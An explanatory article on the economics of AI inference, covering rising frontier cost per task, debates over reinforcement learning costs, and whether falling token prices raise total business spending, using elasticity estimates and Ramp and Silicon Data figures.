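At the frontier, by contrast, the cost per task has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost over time of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks. It rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even though prices per token generally fell. The best-known extreme example is OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 cost about $3,000 per task at its high setting on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles.

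The range is wide because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and only five on each of the other benchmarks, so one unusually expensive model could change the estimate a lot. The data also end in November 2025, and results since then have been more mixed. Cost per task rose 20% in the three months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which would compound to about a doubling each year, but Claude Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on office tasks at a lower cost.

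Gundlach and colleagues report that roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher spending. They regressed the logit of the score on time, first alone and then with the cost of running the benchmark as a second variable. If progress came mostly from higher spending, the time coefficient should shrink once the regression includes cost.

| Benchmark and sample | Time coefficient | Time coefficient at constant cost |
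|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, cost-efficient models | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setters | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, cost-efficient models | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, record-setters | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, cost-efficient models | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified, record-setters | 1.0 | 0.77 |

A coefficient of 1.30 means that the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 3.7 each year. At constant cost, the coefficient is 0.68, which means the odds only doubled each year. So the claim holds for cost-efficient models on GPQA Diamond. Among the record-setters on the same test, controlling for cost doesn't change the coefficient, although seven models are too few to be conclusive. On the mathematics test, controlling for cost raises the record-setters' coefficient. This would mean that higher spending went with lower scores, but it is more likely due to chance,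 because there are only five data points.

Progress in mathematics and software seems to have depended much less on spending. When Gundlach and colleagues compared only models under a fixed cost limit, scores on GPQA Diamond levelled off, but scores on the mathematics and software benchmarks kept rising at about the same pace whatever the limit. On the mathematics test, a model that cost $0.10 to run did about as well as a $1.00 model had done three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is adjusted according to the results, may have improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference.

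### Whether the extra cost lasts

The philosopher Toby Ord is less optimistic about reinforcement learning. In Denain's summary, Ord argues that this training helps mainly by enabling models to make productive use of longer outputs. Customers must pay for those outputs to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each task adds its own inference cost. Ord argues that if further progress depends on longer outputs, the cost per use will remain a burden.

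Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to raise scores, based on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On the AIME, using 100 times more computation for inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. Gaining 60 points from training would therefore take roughly two such increases, or 10,000 times more computation.

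Denain accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to solve tasks a model can already do, and that harder tasks often need more steps. But he considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' computation axes, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Training methods have also very likely improved since o1. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much from extra computation as an older one.

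Denain's main objection is that Ord's cost data include only models that were the best available when they came out, so the data can show what a new ability costs at first but not how long it stays expensive. Denain estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, in line with Gundlach and colleagues. At the faster rate, a large programming job that at first cost $50,000 to do with AI would cost $5,000 after a year and $500 after two.

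This decline counters the claim that the burden is permanent, but it doesn't make the newest abilities cheaper. A company that can wait two years for the programming job benefits from the whole decline. Ord's argument better fits a company that competes by having the best model, because it pays the initial price each time a new model appears.

Denain also gives reasons why the decline might slow or be smaller than it looks. Models below some size may not work well as general agents, no matter how developers train them. Distilled models seem more brittle than large ones and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may overstate how quickly messy real work gets cheaper. The interval for software repairs is too wide to rule this out.

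High initial costs are also less of an obstacle if a person would charge even more for the same work, a point Denain credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A bill of $3,000 is absurd for a visual puzzle that most people can solve in minutes, but cheap for work that would take an engineer a month. A fair test of Ord's concern would count a task as done only if the model finished it for less than, say, a quarter of what a person would charge, and then check whether the longest tasks that qualify keep getting longer. Long tasks would have larger budgets than short ones under this limit, so a model could use more tokens on them and still qualify.

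## Whether cheaper tokens raise total spending

A company whose AI tasks become cheaper can keep the saving or spend it on more tasks. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the second outcome for coal in 1865. James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given job, but coal consumption rose sharply because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. This is the Jevons paradox, a rise in the total use of a resource after people learn to use it more efficiently.

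Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted in January 2025 that the use of AI would soar as it became more efficient. DeepSeek-R1's low price had made investors doubt that the industry would need so many chips. Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, made the stronger claim in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026) that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running so many more agents and automating so much more work that they spend more in total.

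The debate often runs together three claims: that customers use more tokens per task, that they give AI more tasks, and that they spend more money overall. The three are connected:

**Total spending = effective price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks**

*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the consulting firm Bain's finding that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew by 450%. Taken literally, 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price would multiply spending by 2.75. Bain's figure doesn't separate more tokens per task from more tasks. People buy more of almost anything when its price falls, so growth in token use alone isn't a paradox.

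Jevons was also writing about the amount of coal used, not the money spent on it. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power. Its use can grow while customers' spending falls, for example if developers accept lower profits to cut prices.

### How strongly demand has to respond

Whether spending rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is the same at every price, quantity varies as price to the power −*e*. Spending is price times quantity, so:

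**New spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)**

After a price cut, spending rises only if *e* is greater than 1.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price paid by American businesses on Ramp's platform fell 41%, from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. These businesses would have had to buy about 69% more tokens (1.15 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.69) for their spending to stay level. The table shows the effect of the same price fall at different elasticities.

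| Elasticity | Change in tokens bought | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +30% | −23% |
| 1.0 | +69% | 0% |
| 1.1 | +78% | +5% |
| 1.5 | +120% | +30% |
| 2.0 | +186% | +69% |

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from daily data on OpenRouter. They used open-weight models, because several hosting companies sell the same model at different prices. Their regression was:

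**log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + fixed effects + error**

The fixed effects remove anything that affects every host of a model on a given day and any lasting difference between hosts. β therefore measures how a host's sales change when its price changes relative to its rivals' prices. The preferred estimate of β is −1.11, an elasticity of 1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below 1.

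This estimate also overstates how much total demand responds to price. A host that cuts its price wins customers from other hosts of the same model, but that gain disappears if every host cuts its price. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller, although they don't measure it. If they are right, a general price cut lowers total spending in the short run.

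Some of the measured response comes from OpenRouter's software rather than customers' decisions, because the software can choose a host for them partly on price. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* reports an elasticity of almost exactly 1, but it also uses OpenRouter data, so it adds little independent support.

Demirer and colleagues leave open the possibility that yearly price declines raise spending even if daily ones don't. A company may need months to build a product around cheaper tokens, and a comparison of daily prices would miss any resulting increase in spending.

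### Business spending since early 2025

Spending first grew fast. According to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026), businesses' monthly spending on AI quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026, or about 12% a month on average. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold in the year to January 2026. The fourfold increase is presumably smaller because it includes subscriptions. The biggest spenders' costs jumped by 50% or more in about one month out of four.

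Part of this growth came from some employers encouraging "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, rather than from prices. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) describes a dashboard at Meta that ranked the 250 heaviest users. Employees there used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some had agents do research for hours just to climb the rankings. Amazon closed a similar leaderboard after employees ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month.

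Huang and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, spoke to more than 50 business customers around June 2026. Most had set a hard spending limit, and budgets ranged from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars per employee a month. Huang and colleagues considered the stories about exceeded budgets overstated and blamed them on poor incentives. They saw no material risk to AI budgets in the second half of the year and expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's API businesses to keep growing at the same pace.

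Ramp's data soon contradicted that forecast. Phillips (2026) reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* that businesses' spending on tokens was flat in both August and September while their token use rose. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said it was the first time this had happened. August is a poor month to judge by because many engineers are on holiday, but that doesn't explain the flat spending in September.

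OpenRouter customers behaved somewhat differently. Zhao, in *每百万Token跌破1美元！*, a Chinese article about a Goldman Sachs note, cites JPMorgan figures showing that token use there rose about 47% in August and spending rose about 7%. These figures imply that the average price fell about 27% and that the growth in use slightly more than offset the fall.

Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that AI spending recovered slightly in October, rising 1.65% to a new peak, while the average price per million tokens fell 21% in a month. If both figures cover roughly the same purchases, token volume grew by about 29%. Spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

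The trend among the heaviest users is less clear. Kharazian said in late November that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). But median spending among the top 1% of firms rose 9% in October, to $10,200 per employee a month, while spending among the top 10% was roughly flat. In August, the figure for the top 1% had fallen 9.7%, to $7,205. These medians come from a small group of firms, and Ramp revises them as more transactions arrive. It raised July's figure from about $7,400 to $8,000, so a single month's change is weak evidence of a trend.

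### What the price indexes measure

Slok's main evidence was an index from Silicon Data, a company that tracks computing and token prices. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* defines the index as a blended price in dollars per million tokens, and Apollo also calls it a price in its own note under Slok's chart. Slok, however, described it as tracking total spending on language models and noted that it had roughly doubled since late 2025. Rogelberg repeated this reading in an article for Fortune.

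So the average price paid per token had doubled, probably because buyers had moved to more expensive models. Spending was growing strongly for at least part of that period, as Slok said, but a doubling of the average price can't show that cheaper tokens caused that growth. Ramp's monthly record also fits his argument poorly, because spending stopped growing after the average price fell.

Slok could reply that customers are really buying capability, which was getting cheaper all along. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly level during 2025, even though the price of matching any given older model fell steeply. Firms were using the price declines to buy better models. The German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the study, in which the capability score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 in 2025.

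Better models also raise demand, because they can do work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price. None of these studies separates this effect on spending from the effect of lower prices. Businesses will pay only so much for quality, though. In its first month or so, Claude Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

An average price can also fall without any price cut. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens for $100, then starts using agents that reprocess another 100 million cached tokens for $10. Its token use doubles and its average price falls from $1 to $0.55 per million, but its bill rises 10%. Someone who knew only the totals would calculate an elasticity of about 1.2, although no price had changed. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, told Phillips that longer agent sessions with more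 caching were contributing to the fall in average prices.

Switching to cheaper models has the same effect. On Ramp, the frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September, and some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the company-wide default. The two main indexes also cover different purchases, as Phillips's October figures show.

| | Silicon Data | Ramp |
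|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier and open-weight | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2026 peak, per million tokens | $2.07 (late May) | $1.22 (late February) |
| Fall from peak by late October | 54% | 48% |
| Implied price in late October | about $0.95 | about $0.63 |

Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, attributes the decline partly to customers moving from frontier models to open-weight ones. Ramp disagrees, because only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI on its platform use services that offer open-weight models. That figure counts businesses rather than tokens, so it could understate open-weight use if a few of those businesses are very large users. But Ramp's price index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so a move to open-weight models can't directly lower it, and it still fell by almost half. Price cuts, cheaper closed models and caching must therefore explain most of that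 fall. Open-weight models may well have contributed to the decline in Silicon Data's index, which is broader.

A third measure differs from Silicon Data's for early 2026. The research company YipitData combined prices from OpenRouter and the large cloud companies and found a decline of only 6% since the start of the year, after a 39% fall in the second half of 2025. An elasticity calculated from one of these indexes could therefore be very different from one calculated from another.

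Ramp's spending data cover only American businesses that use Ramp, and the token data come from customers of its token-spending software, who are more concentrated in technology than its customers overall. Ramp also sells tools for controlling AI spending, so it benefits when companies worry about their bills. That incentive is a reason to be careful with its commentary, but there is no sign that it distorts the transaction data.

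### A pause or a lasting slowdown

Phillips reports that the price of renting GPUs, the chips that run AI models, rose over 2026 as a whole while token prices fell. Zhao's article, however, says rents for Nvidia's H100 chip were falling around August. Higher rents suggest that demand for computing has stayed strong relative to supply, which is close to what Jevons described for coal. But developers also rent GPUs to train new models, often with investors' money, so higher rents don't show that customers are spending more.

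Phillips concludes that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge, and that the gap is growing. The two price trends can't establish that, because the cost of a token also depends on how many tokens a GPU produces. If better software doubles a GPU's output while the rent on that GPU rises by half, each token costs 25% less to produce.

The case for a pause is that prices fell within a few months, while new uses take longer to develop. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* argued in June that cheaper tokens can lead to enough additional use to keep demand for AI infrastructure growing, even as customers move to cheaper models. Ramp's data shows early signs of new uses. In October, customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. The median firm spent only $16.32 per employee a month,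 so spending outside the technology sector has plenty of room to grow.

Kharazian is more doubtful. Customer service chatbots can often run on cheap, fast models, so they may add many tokens but little revenue. Engineering teams still make up 72% of classified spending, and their spending has fallen from its summer high even though their use has risen. He also estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic get 80% of their revenue from 1% of businesses, mostly venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Cuts by a few of these firms could outweigh growth at thousands of ordinary companies.

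The latest Ramp release also gives little support to the idea that agents working around the clock will soon use up the cheaper tokens. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions, so employees probably still start and supervise most of the work. If so, their time limits how many tokens a company can use, however cheap tokens become. The amount used on Sundays may still have grown, since total use rose so much.

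Some AI use may also disappear from the spending data. Rich Privorotsky, who wrote the Goldman Sachs note, argues that a company with large monthly bills can buy a machine for $5,000 to $15,000 and run smaller models for little more than the cost of electricity. The company would still use tokens, but developers would no longer earn anything from that use.

How soon spending grows again depends heavily on how long prices keep falling. If they fell 21% every month, as they did in October, businesses would have to use about 27% more tokens each month to keep spending level, which would mean using 17 times as many after a year. Prices are very unlikely to fall that fast for long, and once they settle, even modest growth in token use would raise spending again.
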